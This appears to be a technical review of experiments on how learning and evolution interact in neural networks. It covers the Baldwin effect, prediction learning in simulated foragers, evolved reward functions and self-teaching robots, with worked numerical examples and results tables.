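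They divided the network into a head, the final layer that produces the answer, and a body, all the earlier layers. The head has to change for every task because its outputs change meaning. The first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. A network therefore cannot be expected to do better than chance before it has seen any examples, however useful its features are, so its accuracy at birth does not measure the quality of the body.

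Raghu and colleagues trained starting weights with MAML, then let only the head (the final layer) learn during testing. Compared with letting all layers learn, this lowered accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with five classes and one example of each, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five examples of each. When all layers learned, the head's responses to images changed a great deal, but those of the body (the earlier layers) hardly changed.

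They also removed the body's inner-loop learning during training, so that only the outer loop could change the body. This simpler method, called ANIL (for "almost no inner loop"), performed about as well as MAML on image recognition and on several tasks in which a simulated agent learns from rewards. Finally, they removed the head and classified each new image by comparing the body's response to it with the body's responses to the labelled examples.

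| Method | Accuracy, one example per class | Accuracy, five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML: the whole network learns | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| ANIL: only the head learns | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No head and no learning during testing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| No head, with random features in the body | 32.9% | 43.2% |

The features, which the outer loop learned, therefore account for most of the performance on this benchmark. The inner loop still mattered during outer-loop training. A network trained on all the tasks together, without a head that adapted to each, scored 26.5% with one example per class and 34.2% with five, worse than random features.

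Reused features may help less when a new task differs more from the earlier ones. The new classes in these tests came from the same image collections as the classes used by the outer loop. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reviews later work on BOIL, a method whose inner loop changes the body but not the head. BOIL outperformed MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset, which suggests that changing the body helps when its existing features no longer fit.

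### When the gain from learning grows

In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, Luo, Stuurman and colleagues (2022) measured the difference between robots' performance before and after learning. The simulated robots inherited instructions for building a body and a controller, and had to move towards targets in three directions. The learning method was a small evolutionary algorithm, not gradient descent. It started with the inherited controller and nine altered copies, and improved them over ten rounds.

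Luo and colleagues used Baldwinian inheritance and left Lamarckian inheritance for future work. Averaged over ten runs, the gain from learning grew steadily across 30 generations and showed no sign of levelling off. Since every robot had the same learning budget, the growth must have come from changes in the inherited bodies and controllers.

Luo and colleagues conclude that later generations were better learners, but a growing difference between scores before and after learning does not by itself establish this. Suppose early robots score 1 before learning and 3 afterwards. If later bodies double the score of any controller, the scores become 2 and 6, and the gain rises from 2 to 4 although learning still triples performance.

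Learning also changed the bodies that evolved, although it acted only on the controllers. Robots that evolved with learning had more limbs and were more symmetrical than those that evolved without it. After the same total number of tests, the best robots were much better with learning, but average fitness was slightly higher without it.

### Switching learning off in evolved chess players

Testing the same genotype with learning on and off shows more directly how much an evolved individual depends on learning. Resendez Prado (2026) did this with chess programs in *Personality Requires Struggle*. In each program, a fixed neural network proposed moves and eight small evolved networks adjusted its preferences. During a game, a Hebbian rule changed the evolved networks' weights according to the activity passing through their connections and, in this case, a reward. Offspring did not inherit these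 changes.

After 50 generations, populations with and without learning had similar average fitness, 0.471 and 0.485. Resendez Prado then took two genotypes from different learning populations, one that often made the expected move and one that rarely did. Each played 100 games with learning and 100 without against a chess program set to three levels of strength. The table gives their scores, counting a draw as half a win.

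| Genotype | Learning | Weakest opponent | Middle opponent | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional player | Off | 25% | 32% | 25% |
| Conventional player | On | 41% | 44% | 37% |
| Unconventional player | Off | 34% | 25% | 17% |
| Unconventional player | On | 25% | 4% | 5% |

Learning helped the conventional player and harmed the unconventional one, although both came from populations that had evolved with learning. The unconventional player had scored 65% during evolution, when each evaluation lasted only 20 games, but scored 25% against the same opponent in this test. It may therefore have been selected partly by luck.

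Resendez Prado describes the conventional player as a case of partial genetic assimilation because, without learning, it matched the expected move 44% of the time, compared with a baseline of 22.5%. But populations that had never been able to learn averaged 41.8%, so selection could produce a similar result without any learned behavior to assimilate. The baseline also may not be comparable, because it counts how often the move-proposing network agrees with the opponent program, while the paper defines the evolved players' agreement as matching the move-proposing network. Resendez Prado acknowledges that a full demonstration of the Baldwin effect would require tracking assimilation over hundreds of generations.

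### Dividing a network between evolution and learning

Some experiments let selection set one part of a network and learning set another. Ge and Cheng (2026) did this in one version of *Neuroevolution Arena*, a simulated world in which up to 10,000 cells, each with its own network, compete for space. Mutation and crossover changed the layer that processes a cell's inputs, while rewards during life changed the layers that choose its actions.

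Offspring with two parents inherited the average of their parents' learned weights in most of the action layers, and only the final layer started afresh. Ge and Cheng therefore call the inheritance "Lamarckian-like" and state that a fixed division between evolved and learned layers does not by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

Ge and Cheng switched off all learning before the trained networks competed, so their main tests could not demonstrate a Baldwin effect either. Among the smaller networks, those with the divided design had more than twice the training fitness of those that only evolved, but the networks that only evolved won more of the later contests (11 out of 15, against 9). Ge and Cheng write that an experiment to show a Baldwin effect would have to vary which layers learn and when, and measure how much individuals adapt during testing.

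## What happens when learners are selected for one task and taught another?

In most of the experiments so far, individuals learned the same task that determined their fitness. Animals rarely get such direct instruction, because nothing around them indicates which changes in behaviour would bring them more offspring. But an animal can sense what happens after it moves, so it can learn to predict the consequences of its own actions. In *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, Nolfi, Elman and Parisi (1994) selected simulated animals for finding food but taught them only to make these predictions. Populations that learned to predict found more food on average than populations that did not learn.

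### The food-finding experiment

Each animal lives on a grid with scattered pieces of food, and eats a piece by stepping on its cell. A neural network with four inputs, seven hidden units and four outputs controls the animal. Two inputs give the distance and angle to the nearest food, and the other two give the action the animal is about to take (turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still). Two outputs determine the next action, and the other two predict the distance and angle to the nearest food after the current action.

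After each action, the animal senses where the nearest food is. The program compares this with the prediction and adjusts the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the changes for gradient descent. The next sensory reading serves as the correct answer, so no teacher is needed.

The network has 28 connections from the inputs to the hidden units, 14 from the hidden units to the prediction outputs, and 14 from the hidden units to the action outputs. Learning never changes the connections to the action outputs, but it still affects how the animal moves because the action outputs depend on the same hidden units as the predictions.

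The population has 100 animals, and fitness is the amount of food an animal eats in its lifetime. The 20 fittest each leave five copies of the weights they were born with, and mutation adds a random number to five weights in each copy. Carse and Oreland, who repeated the experiment, give the remaining settings in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (2000): a grid of 10 by 10 cells, a lifetime of 5,000 actions, new food every 50 actions, and mutations between −1 and 1.

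Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in their review *Learning and Evolution*, report the results of ten runs with learning and ten without. Average fitness rose faster and further with learning, and the difference was statistically significant from generation 25, but the best individuals were no better with learning than without. After the first few generations, animals also became better at finding food during their lives, mostly in the first few of the 20 periods of a lifetime, then became slightly worse late in life.

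Nolfi and colleagues never rewarded prediction, but selection for finding food made the animals better at learning it. Later generations predicted no better at birth than the first generation, but they predicted better after the same amount of experience. Networks in Midler and Vazquez's item-attribute task also came to learn faster without performing better at birth, but in that experiment selection rewarded the task they were learning.

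### Dynamic correlation

Nolfi and colleagues explain these results by imagining two surfaces over the space of all possible weights. Height on the fitness surface is how much food a network with those weights would find, and height on the learning surface is how well it would predict. Learning moves a network uphill on the learning surface, and this may take it up or down on the fitness surface, depending on where it starts. A region of dynamic correlation is one where climbing the learning surface also tends to increase fitness.

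If F(w) is the food-finding ability of a network with weights w, and L(w) is its prediction error, a small step of gradient descent with step size α changes F by about

−α ∇L(w) · ∇F(w)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The change is positive wherever the direction that reduces prediction error also leads to more food. Since the gradients vary across weight space, two tasks can be dynamically correlated in one region and not in another.

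Suppose two networks find the same amount of food at birth, but learning to predict improves only the first one's food-finding. The first eats more over its lifetime and has more offspring, so selection moves the population into regions of dynamic correlation, where learning to predict also improves food-finding. The correlation need not hold at every step, because fitness depends on the whole lifetime. If the fitness surface has a narrow peak, the best place to be born may be slightly below it, on the side from which learning will carry the network over the top.

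### Relearning after mutation

Inman Harvey proposed a different explanation in *Relearning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1996). Selection in the food-finding experiment is severe. Each parent leaves five copies, so one animal can have 125 descendants after three generations, enough to fill the population. Most of the population then consists of mutants of a single good network. Harvey argued that learning tends to move the mutants' weights back towards those of the original network, even if the learned task has nothing to do with finding food. That would improve the average animal without improving the best.

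Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, give the geometrical reason. Suppose a network has two weights. It finds the most food when they are at A = (0, 0), and less the further they are from A. It predicts best when they are at C = (2, 0), and learning moves them towards C in a straight line. Mutation has moved them to a distance of 1 from A.

| Weights after mutation | Distance from A before learning | Closest distance to A during learning |
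|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.59 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.89 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The first mutant passes through A on its way to C, and the next two come closer to A than where they started. Only the last moves away from A immediately. If learning continued all the way to C, all four would end at a distance of 2 from A, so the benefit is temporary.

If mutation moves the network in a random direction, learning at first brings it closer to A two-thirds of the time. Under the same assumptions, Harvey and Stone's formula gives 75% for three weights, 94% for ten and more than 99.9% for 42, the number that learning can change in the food-finding network. But the improvement is usually small, because in a space with many dimensions a random mutation is nearly always almost at right angles to the direction from A to C, as in the third row. The typical mutant gets only about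 a tenth closer to A.

Harvey and Stone also tested the effect in networks that had learned 100 pairs of patterns. They disturbed the weights at random, then trained the networks on five new pairs. After one pass through the new pairs, performance on the original 100 had improved in 248 of 380 trials, or 65%. The effect is real but weaker than the geometry predicts for a network with about 2,000 weights. Real training does not follow a straight line, and many different sets of weights may solve the new task equally well.

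### Tests of the two explanations

The explanations make different predictions about networks that evolved without learning. If learning repairs mutations, it should also help the mutated descendants of these networks. If it helps only in regions of dynamic correlation, there is no reason to expect a benefit, because selection never favoured such regions in their ancestors.

Nolfi (1999) defended dynamic correlation with new data in *How learning and evolution interact*. In the main test, as Nolfi and Floreano describe it, networks that had evolved without learning and carried the usual mutations learned to predict for the first time and became significantly worse at finding food.

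In Nolfi's interpretation, a population of learners does not settle at A. Suppose that, in the two-weight example, learning moves a network one unit towards C over its lifetime. A network born at A ends life 1 unit from A, and its average distance from A is 0.5. A network born at (−0.5, 0) passes through A halfway through life, so its average distance is 0.25. Selection favours the second network because it does better over its lifetime, despite being worse at birth.

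Carse and Oreland tested both explanations further. They ran the simulation 20 times with learning and 20 times without, each for 50 generations, and confirmed that learning improved average fitness but not peak fitness. They then took the best individual from the final generation of each run, produced 2,000 mutants of it, and measured how much food the original and its mutants found with learning on and off.

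| Networks tested | Food found with learning off | Food found with learning on |
|---|---|---|
| Best individuals from evolution without learning | 674 | 242 |
| Mutants of these individuals | 351 | 192 |
| Best individuals from evolution with learning | 490 | 646 |
| Mutants of these individuals | 315 | 406 |

Learning reduced the food found by the mutants in the second row by 45%, the opposite of what Harvey had predicted. The networks that evolved with learning also provide evidence against the relearning explanation. Learning helped them find 156 more pieces of food when they were intact, but only 91 more when they were mutated. If learning mainly repaired mutations, the mutants should have gained more than the intact networks.

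The table partly supports dynamic correlation, because the networks that evolved with learning find more food when they learn, even before mutation. But this does not explain why the average animal does better in a population that learns. Carse and Oreland compared the 20 parents in each generation, before mutation had altered their copies, and found the same average fitness with and without learning. The advantage appeared only after mutation. The table shows a similar pattern: the best learners find no more food than the best non-learners (646 against 674), but the learners' mutants find more than the non-learners' mutants (406 against 351).

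This resistance to mutation seems to come from the starting weights rather than from learning during life. Mutants of the networks that evolved with learning kept 64% of the unmutated network's fitness with learning off and 63% with it on, compared with 52% for mutants of the networks that evolved without learning.

### Resistance to mutation

Carse and Oreland tentatively proposed a third explanation, based on how the network chooses actions. Its two action outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, which the program rounds to 0 or 1. A slight change in the weights can shift the outputs from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, which makes the animal turn right instead of left. The fitness surface therefore has level areas separated by cliffs.

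In some networks, a small change to the weights they are born with would make them perform much worse. If such a network doesn't learn, it can do as well as one whose weights tolerate larger changes, although many of its mutated offspring will do much worse. If it learns, its weights change throughout life, so it may get worse during its own lifetime and find less food. Selection then favours learning networks whose starting weights tolerate larger changes, and their offspring tolerate mutation better.

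To test this, Carse and Oreland measured how far the action outputs were from 0.5. Added up over 5,000 actions, the distance averaged 2,375 for the best networks evolved with learning and 2,094 for the best evolved without it, a statistically significant difference. Networks whose outputs were closer to 0.5 also lost more fitness when mutated. The correlation between distance from 0.5 and fitness loss was −0.89 for networks evolved without learning and −0.60 for those evolved with it. In their journal article of the same year, they argue that neither earlier explanation fully accounts for the effect.

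These correlations fit the explanation but do not show that the rounding causes the advantage. A more direct test would be to evolve animals whose movements vary smoothly with the network's outputs and see whether the advantage disappears.

### A replication in a continuous world

*Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, a student project by Nayak and Fox, came close to such a test, although its purpose was to find out whether the 1994 results would hold in a more realistic world. Simulated robots drove around a circular arena about eight metres across and collected pucks as food. Each robot's network controlled its speed and turning. In one of the two populations, the network also learned to predict the next sensor readings.

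Over the 50 generations, the populations with and without learning did not differ significantly in the average number of pucks collected. The learners were slightly ahead until generation 40, after which the non-learners overtook them. The best robot in each generation collected 10.1 pucks on average without learning and 8.9 with it. Later generations of learners did not learn to predict faster than earlier ones. When given the chance to learn, the best robots from the population without learning reached lower prediction errors than the best learners.

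Carse and Oreland's explanation could account for the missing advantage, since small changes in weights need not produce abrupt changes in a robot's movement. Nayak and Fox suggest another possible cause, a lack of dynamic correlation between the two tasks. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it had only 20 robots per generation and one run per condition. The simulator also crashed every 10 to 15 hours, and Nayak and Fox restarted it from saved weights. Their significance tests compare generations within a single run, which are not independent because each descends from the last. A chance discovery by one robot could have given the non-learners their late lead.

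### Learning part of a skill

In the food-finding experiment, prediction and finding food are separate tasks. James Stone's *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (2007) examines an intermediate case, in which individuals learn half of a skill but their fitness depends on the whole skill.

Stone began with an effect known from memory research. People learned the positions of letters on a rearranged keyboard and then partly forgot them. When they relearned some of the positions, they also recovered others they had not practised. Stone calls this free-lunch learning. It can occur in a neural network because every weight contributes to many associations, so relearning some associations moves the shared weights closer to their earlier values. Stone and Jupp (2007) proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that the effect becomes more likely as the number of weights increases.

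Evolution can produce networks that benefit in this way without having learned anything before. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. The first half of the skill requires a = b, and the second requires b = 0, so only (0, 0) satisfies both. Practising only the second half moves the network to the nearest point where b = 0.

| Weights at birth | Correct at birth | Weights after learning the second half | Correct after learning |
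|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | First half only | (1, 0) | Second half only |
| (0, 1) | Neither half | (0, 0) | Both halves |

The network born at (1, 1) has the first half right at birth but loses it when it learns the second half. The network born at (0, 1) has neither half right at birth, but the same training gets both right. If fitness depends on performance after learning, selection favours the network born at (0, 1).

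Stone's simulation had populations of 1,000 networks with 20 weights each. Each network learned ten of the 20 input-output associations that made up the skill. Fitness depended mainly on performance on all 20 after learning, with a small penalty for errors at birth. After about 30 generations, learning ten associations left the networks with almost no error on the other ten. In a comparison group, Stone chose the inputs so that learning one set of ten could not affect the other. These populations took about 60 generations to reduce their error on the unlearned ten to less than 1, and populations without learning took even longer.

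The networks also came to perform better at birth on the unpractised half than networks in either comparison group. Free-lunch learning therefore sped up genetic assimilation too, although a heavier penalty for errors at birth would have favoured inborn performance more strongly.

Stone ran a further control to test Harvey's argument that learning any task can help. When Stone replaced the practised associations with new random ones in every generation, evolution was slower than in any of the three main conditions. In this model, the advantage depended on learning the same associations for many generations, which allowed selection to find weights suited to them.

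### Selecting for one outcome while training on another

Carse and Oreland's results show that the effect of a training task depends on whether the learner's ancestors evolved with it, since the architecture, world and two tasks were the same in both populations. Nayak and Fox found the same pattern in their robots. The best individual from each population collected far fewer pucks when they switched learning off in a robot that had evolved with it, or on in one that had evolved without it.

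Selecting for an outcome can therefore make training on a different task useful for that outcome, even if that training would otherwise do harm. This works only if learning changes something the two tasks share. In the food-finding network, they share the connections from the inputs to the hidden units. If learning had changed only the connections to the prediction outputs, it could not have affected the animal's movements, so selection for food could not have favoured one way of learning over another.

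The good result also still depends on the training. Nolfi and Floreano note that food-finding did not become fully inborn, although an animal born with the ability would have eaten more early in life. One reason is that animals learned so quickly that they lost little by having to learn. Another is that backpropagation adjusts many weights together, while mutation changes five at random, so a few learning steps may achieve what would take a very long series of mutations. The same obstacle prevented assimilation in Mayley's second experiment.

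Even a small change in what individuals learn can remove the benefit. Carse and Oreland took mutants of networks that had evolved with learning and taught them to predict the angle to the food anticlockwise instead of clockwise, from the same inputs. Learning the reversed task made them worse at finding food. Under Harvey's explanation, learning an unrelated task should have made them better. But the reversed task may conflict with the original one and push the shared weights in the opposite direction, so the result is better evidence of how closely starting weights can depend on a particular learning task than of the effect of unrelated learning.

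## What happens when selection also sets the goal the learner pursues?

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter decided what counted as successful learning. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi chose prediction as the training task, and Hinton and Nowlan gave every individual the ability to recognise the working pattern. An experimenter can instead put the learner's goal into the genotype, so that selection shapes that goal as well as how individuals behave at birth.

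Selection depends on a single number from each individual, its count of offspring, whereas the individual's senses supply information throughout its life. Nolfi and Floreano point out that an inherited goal can turn this information into a learning signal.

A goal set by selection may differ from fitness, may still raise fitness in the conditions where it evolved, and may lower fitness in other conditions. These claims need separate tests. An experimenter can inspect the goal to see whether it differs from fitness, and can compare learners that pursue it with learners rewarded for fitness itself to see whether it raises fitness. Testing whether it lowers fitness elsewhere requires moving the learners to conditions that played no part in selection.

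### Evolutionary reinforcement learning

David Ackley and Michael Littman introduced the best-known design in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Each agent inherits two neural networks. The action network chooses its moves, and its weights change as the agent learns from rewards. The evaluation network turns the same sensory inputs into a single number that rates the agent's situation, and its weights never change during life. The reward for a move is the change in this rating:

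r = E(situation after the move) − E(situation before it)

The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls. Agents die when their energy or health runs out and reproduce when they have enough energy; the program doesn't calculate a fitness score. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a later, similar design in which agents inherit a reward function and their births and deaths depend on their age and energy.

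In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the 1991 world and published its settings, so we can work through one step of learning. Suppose a simplified agent senses only plants to its north. The signal is 1 if the plant is in the next cell and 0.83 if it is two cells away. Suppose also that the evaluation network multiplies the signal by 2 and applies the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the agent steps from two cells away to one, the network's rating rises from σ(1.67) = 0.84 to σ(2) = 0.88, so the reward is +0.04.

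The learning rule uses only the sign of the reward. It changes each weight w in the action network by

Δw = α × sign(r) × ∂(ln p)/∂w

where p is the probability that the network gave to the move the agent made, and α is the learning rate, here 0.05. Suppose p = σ(0.83w) and w starts at 0, so the agent had a 50% chance of stepping north. The derivative is then 0.83 × (1 − p), or 0.42, so w rises by 0.021. The next time the agent is in this situation, its chance of stepping north is 50.4%. The program repeats the update up to 20 times but stops as soon as the network produces the rewarded move again. After a negative reward, it stops as soon as the network produces a different move.

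If the evaluation weight were −2 instead of 2, the rating would fall from 0.16 to 0.12, and the same step would make the agent less likely to approach plants, so it would learn to avoid its own food. Hunger could not correct the mistake, because it affects learning only through the evaluation network.

Even an evaluation weight of 2 is not enough by itself to teach the agent to eat plants. When the agent steps onto the plant and eats it, the plant disappears from view and the rating drops from 0.88 to 0.5. The agent would therefore learn to approach plants but not to eat them, unless the evaluation network also gave enough weight to another input, the agent's energy.

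Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, note that Ackley and Littman evolved secondary rewards directly. A primary reward, such as the taste of food, is inborn. A secondary reward is one that an animal has learned to associate with a primary reward, such as the sight of a place where it has eaten. In Ackley and Littman's design, the agent inherits ratings of the situations along the whole route to the food, so it only has to learn which moves lead to the promising ones.

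### When the behaviour becomes inborn

Ackley and Littman compared agents that both evolved and learned with agents that only learned, agents that only evolved, agents with fixed random weights, and agents that moved at random. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, populations that both evolved and learned significantly outlived the rest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. But Ackley and Littman reported no measures of variation or statistical tests.

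In runs of more than 3 million time steps, agents at first had to learn to approach plants, guided by evaluation networks that rated plants as good. Over the generations, approaching plants became an inborn tendency of the action network, as the Baldwin effect predicts. Ackley and Littman then observed that a well-adapted action network protected a badly adapted evaluation network from selection, an effect they called shielding.

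The 2026 settings suggest how this could happen. Suppose an agent is born with a w of 4, so that it steps towards a plant two cells away 97% of the time, but its evaluation network rates plants as bad. Even with the repeated updates, each approach lowers w by no more than about 0.04 on average. Removing the inborn tendency would take around 100 approaches, and by then the agent could have eaten and reproduced many times. Selection against the bad evaluation is therefore weak, so mutations in the evaluation network can accumulate.

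The goal could evolve here, unlike the recognition of success in the 1987 model. It stopped matching fitness in the same world where it had once been useful. If that world later changed and agents had to learn again what to eat, the degraded evaluations could mislead them.

### The 2026 re-implementation

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent. A trial ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps. They also tested "programmatic" agents, which used short lists of adjustable if-then rules instead of neural networks.

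| Type of agent | Mean survival of the population, in steps | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Neural, learning alone | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neural, fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% |
| Neural, evolution alone | 837 | 2.3% |
| Programmatic, evolution and learning | 1,277 | 22.6% |
| Programmatic, learning alone | 1,149 | 13.8% |
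| Programmatic, evolution alone | 1,013 | 6.4% |

As in 1991, neural populations that both evolved and learned survived longest, and those that only learned outlasted those that only evolved. The differences are too large to be due to chance. Surprisingly, neural populations that only evolved did worse than those with fixed random weights, and even worse than random walkers. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't explain this, but it suggests that selection had not had time to produce useful inborn behaviour.

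The trials were very short for an evolutionary experiment, with a limit of 2,000 steps. An agent with full energy that finds no food starves after about 333 moves, and half of the neural populations with both processes were extinct by step 888. Ackley and Littman saw inborn behaviour and shielding in runs at least 1,500 times as long as that limit. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo list such runs as future work. They don't report what the evaluation networks came to score highly, so their results can't show whether an evolved goal differed from fitness.

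Inheritance added 61 steps to the mean survival of neural learners. Agents inherit both an evaluation network and the starting weights of an action network, so selection for improvements in either could explain the gain. Giving evolved evaluation networks to agents with random action networks would separate the two effects.

It is also unclear what goal the agents with "learning alone" were learning to pursue. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define this condition only as learning without evolutionary inheritance, and don't say how they set the evaluation network's weights. If those weights were random, an agent would be about as likely to learn to avoid plants as to approach them. Yet these populations outlived those with fixed random weights by 109 steps.

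One possible reason is that a population survives for as long as its last member. Suppose that half the agents learn to approach food and half learn to avoid it. Those that avoid it starve early, but the others may outlive any agent with fixed random behaviour. Deaths would then remove agents with bad goals within a generation, even though no offspring inherited the good ones. Learning could also help under many different goals by breaking up useless habits, such as repeatedly walking into a wall. Recording the survivors' evaluation weights would show how much of the benefit came from goals that happened to be good.

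In the paper's formal description of the problem, each agent receives a constant reward for every step it stays alive, which would make survival the goal. But the learning rule does not use that reward and responds only to changes in the evaluation. The experimenters measured survival and selection acted on it, but the agents learned to raise their evaluations.

The programmatic agents that only learned survived 74 steps longer than the neural agents that both evolved and learned. In such a short run, the form the experimenters chose for the networks or rules mattered more than whether neural agents could inherit their starting weights and goals.

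### Networks that supply their own teaching signal

An evaluation network rates situations, so the agent has to try a move before it can learn whether the move was good. In 1993, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi made the inherited goal more specific. In their self-teaching (or "auto-teaching") networks, one set of weights determines the actions and changes during life. A second set stays fixed and turns the same sensory inputs into target outputs. After each step, gradient descent moves the actual outputs towards these targets. Selection sets both the teaching weights and the starting values of the first set.

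Robinson and Bullinaria recount in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures* that Nolfi and Parisi's self-teaching agents found food better than agents with fixed weights. In the same year, Williams and Bounds got the opposite result on a similar task, where simple networks without a hidden layer did better than the more complex self-teaching ones. Nolfi and Parisi later placed simulated robots at random in one of two environments, with dark or white walls, which required different ways of searching. Self-teaching robots did better than robots with fixed weights because they could adjust to their environment instead of using a compromise strategy for both.

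Nolfi and Parisi argued that the best teaching signals are not the correct answers. One reason is that a learning step may move the output only part of the way to its target. Suppose the desired output is 1 and each step closes 10% of the gap between the output and the target. If the output starts at 0, a target of 10 brings it to 1 in one step, while a target of 1 brings it only to 0.1.

| Output at birth | Target | Output after 5 steps | Output after 50 steps |
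|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 2.44 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An individual that starts at 0 and is tested after five steps does better with an exaggerated target of 2.44 than with the correct target of 1. Selection on the result after five steps can't distinguish an individual with this exaggerated target from one that starts at 1 and has the correct target. After 50 steps, the individual with the exaggerated target is badly wrong, while the other is still right.

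Robinson and Bullinaria's own experiments include a case where the teaching signal must differ from the desired action. Their agents live on a grid where food appears only during the first 300 days of each 600-day year. To survive the winter, an agent has to bury food in summer and eat it later. Fitness is the number of days survived, up to 5,000.

When agents could sense the season and their own energy, self-teaching did not help, since fixed weights could specify when to bury food and when to eat it. Robinson and Bullinaria then removed these two senses, so an agent standing on food had the same inputs in summer and winter. Agents with fixed weights always ate the food and survived for about 410 days. Self-teaching agents buried food early in life, then switched to eating it, and survived for about 450 days.

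Because the teaching weights are fixed, the target for an agent standing on food is the same all year, so it can't be the right action in both seasons. Selection had found starting weights, teaching weights and a learning rate that together made the behaviour change at a useful time. The agents had learned nothing about the season, and the gradual change in their weights determined when they switched behaviour. With one learning rate for the whole network, they could switch only once. When selection could set a separate rate for each weight, agents switched repeatedly, and many reached the limit of 5,000 days.

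### Rewards that beat fitness at its own game

Singh and colleagues asked more directly what reward selection would favour. They define the optimal reward function, r*, as the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a learner's whole life when it learns from the reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over lifetimes and environments. The candidates include the fitness-based reward, which the learner receives exactly when its fitness increases. Singh and colleagues tried thousands of reward functions and picked the best rather than simulating evolution, so their results show what selection would favour but not whether a population would find it.

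In one experiment, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between environments but stay the same throughout an agent's life. Only eating directly increases fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave 1.0 to an agent that had just eaten and was thirsty, 0.5 to one that had just eaten and was not thirsty, −0.01 to one that was hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 to one that was both hungry and thirsty.

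This reward function penalises thirst by 0.04 when the agent is hungry, although thirst by itself doesn't reduce fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one had some penalty of this kind, but its size mattered a great deal. When the penalty was too large, agents spent more time free of thirst but didn't eat often enough. The reward function encoded the value of water, which was the same in every environment, and the agent had to learn where the water was.

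A second experiment put food in two boxes, which an agent had to open before it could eat. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalised hunger slightly less beside a box that had just opened (−0.01) than elsewhere (−0.05). Agents with this reward opened the empty boxes throughout the first half of life and could collect food efficiently as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about the boxes at that point. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play.

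The largest difference comes from a 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The agent looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the agent can't see the new worm until it gets there. The agent builds a model of the world from experience and always takes the action the model rates best. The model bases its predictions on the agent's current observation alone, so it keeps predicting food where the agent has eaten before.

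| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only (the fitness-based reward) | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent whose goal was identical to fitness got stuck and did far worse than an agent with no goal. The best reward function put most of its weight on novelty, which made the agent search the corridors systematically despite its faulty model. Since this goal makes up for a defect in this learner, a different learner might need a different goal.

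These experiments show that the best goal for a learner can differ from fitness. They are weaker evidence that an evolved goal serves fitness where it evolved, because the method partly guarantees that result. The fitness-based reward was one of the candidates, so the best candidate could not do worse than it in the environments used for selection. The experiments do show that the best candidate's advantage can be very large. A less thorough search, such as mutation and selection in a small population, might settle on a goal that works less well than the fitness-based reward.

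According to Singh and colleagues, the difference would eventually disappear if an agent lived long enough in a stable environment and its learning method was sure to find the best behaviour. A simple fitness-based reward would then lead the agent to maximise fitness. Even so, a different reward might be better over the agent's whole life if it made learning faster.

### Outside the conditions of selection

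Singh and colleagues scored reward functions only on the kinds of environments they had chosen them for, so they did not test whether the goals fail elsewhere. Some probably would, judging by the reward values they reported. If new worms always appeared in the same place, an agent rewarded only for eating could stay there. The agent with the best reward function gets 0.147 for eating a worm but 0.989 × (1 − 1/10), or 0.89, for an action it has not taken for ten steps, so it would probably keep leaving the food to explore empty corridors.

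In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag tested self-teaching robots for longer than the period used to select them. They simulated the robots from Nolfi and Parisi's experiment with dark and white walls. A robot had to find a target it could not sense in an arena of 60 by 20 centimetres without hitting a wall. Each attempt, or epoch, lasted up to 500 steps, and selection depended on performance over ten epochs. They then let the best evolved robots run for 1,000 epochs while their weights continued to change.

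On average, these robots hit the walls in about 400 of the 1,000 epochs. The best robot crashed 142 times, starting after about 300 epochs, and another began to crash right after the tenth. Godzik and colleagues reason that the robots can do anything after the tenth epoch because their behaviour from then on doesn't affect selection. The inherited teaching signal only had to produce good behaviour for ten epochs, like the exaggerated target in the five-step example.

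In the long test, the walls also changed colour every ten epochs, so a robot that failed after its tenth epoch had both outlived the lifetime it was selected for and met a new environment. However, self-teaching robots also crashed very often under other schedules, including one in which the walls stayed white for the first 100 epochs. The robots may have been less reliable to begin with than their scores suggested. Godzik and colleagues could not fully reproduce Nolfi and Parisi's results, and the best robots' scores varied so much with starting position that their scores on a second test never came close to those on the first.

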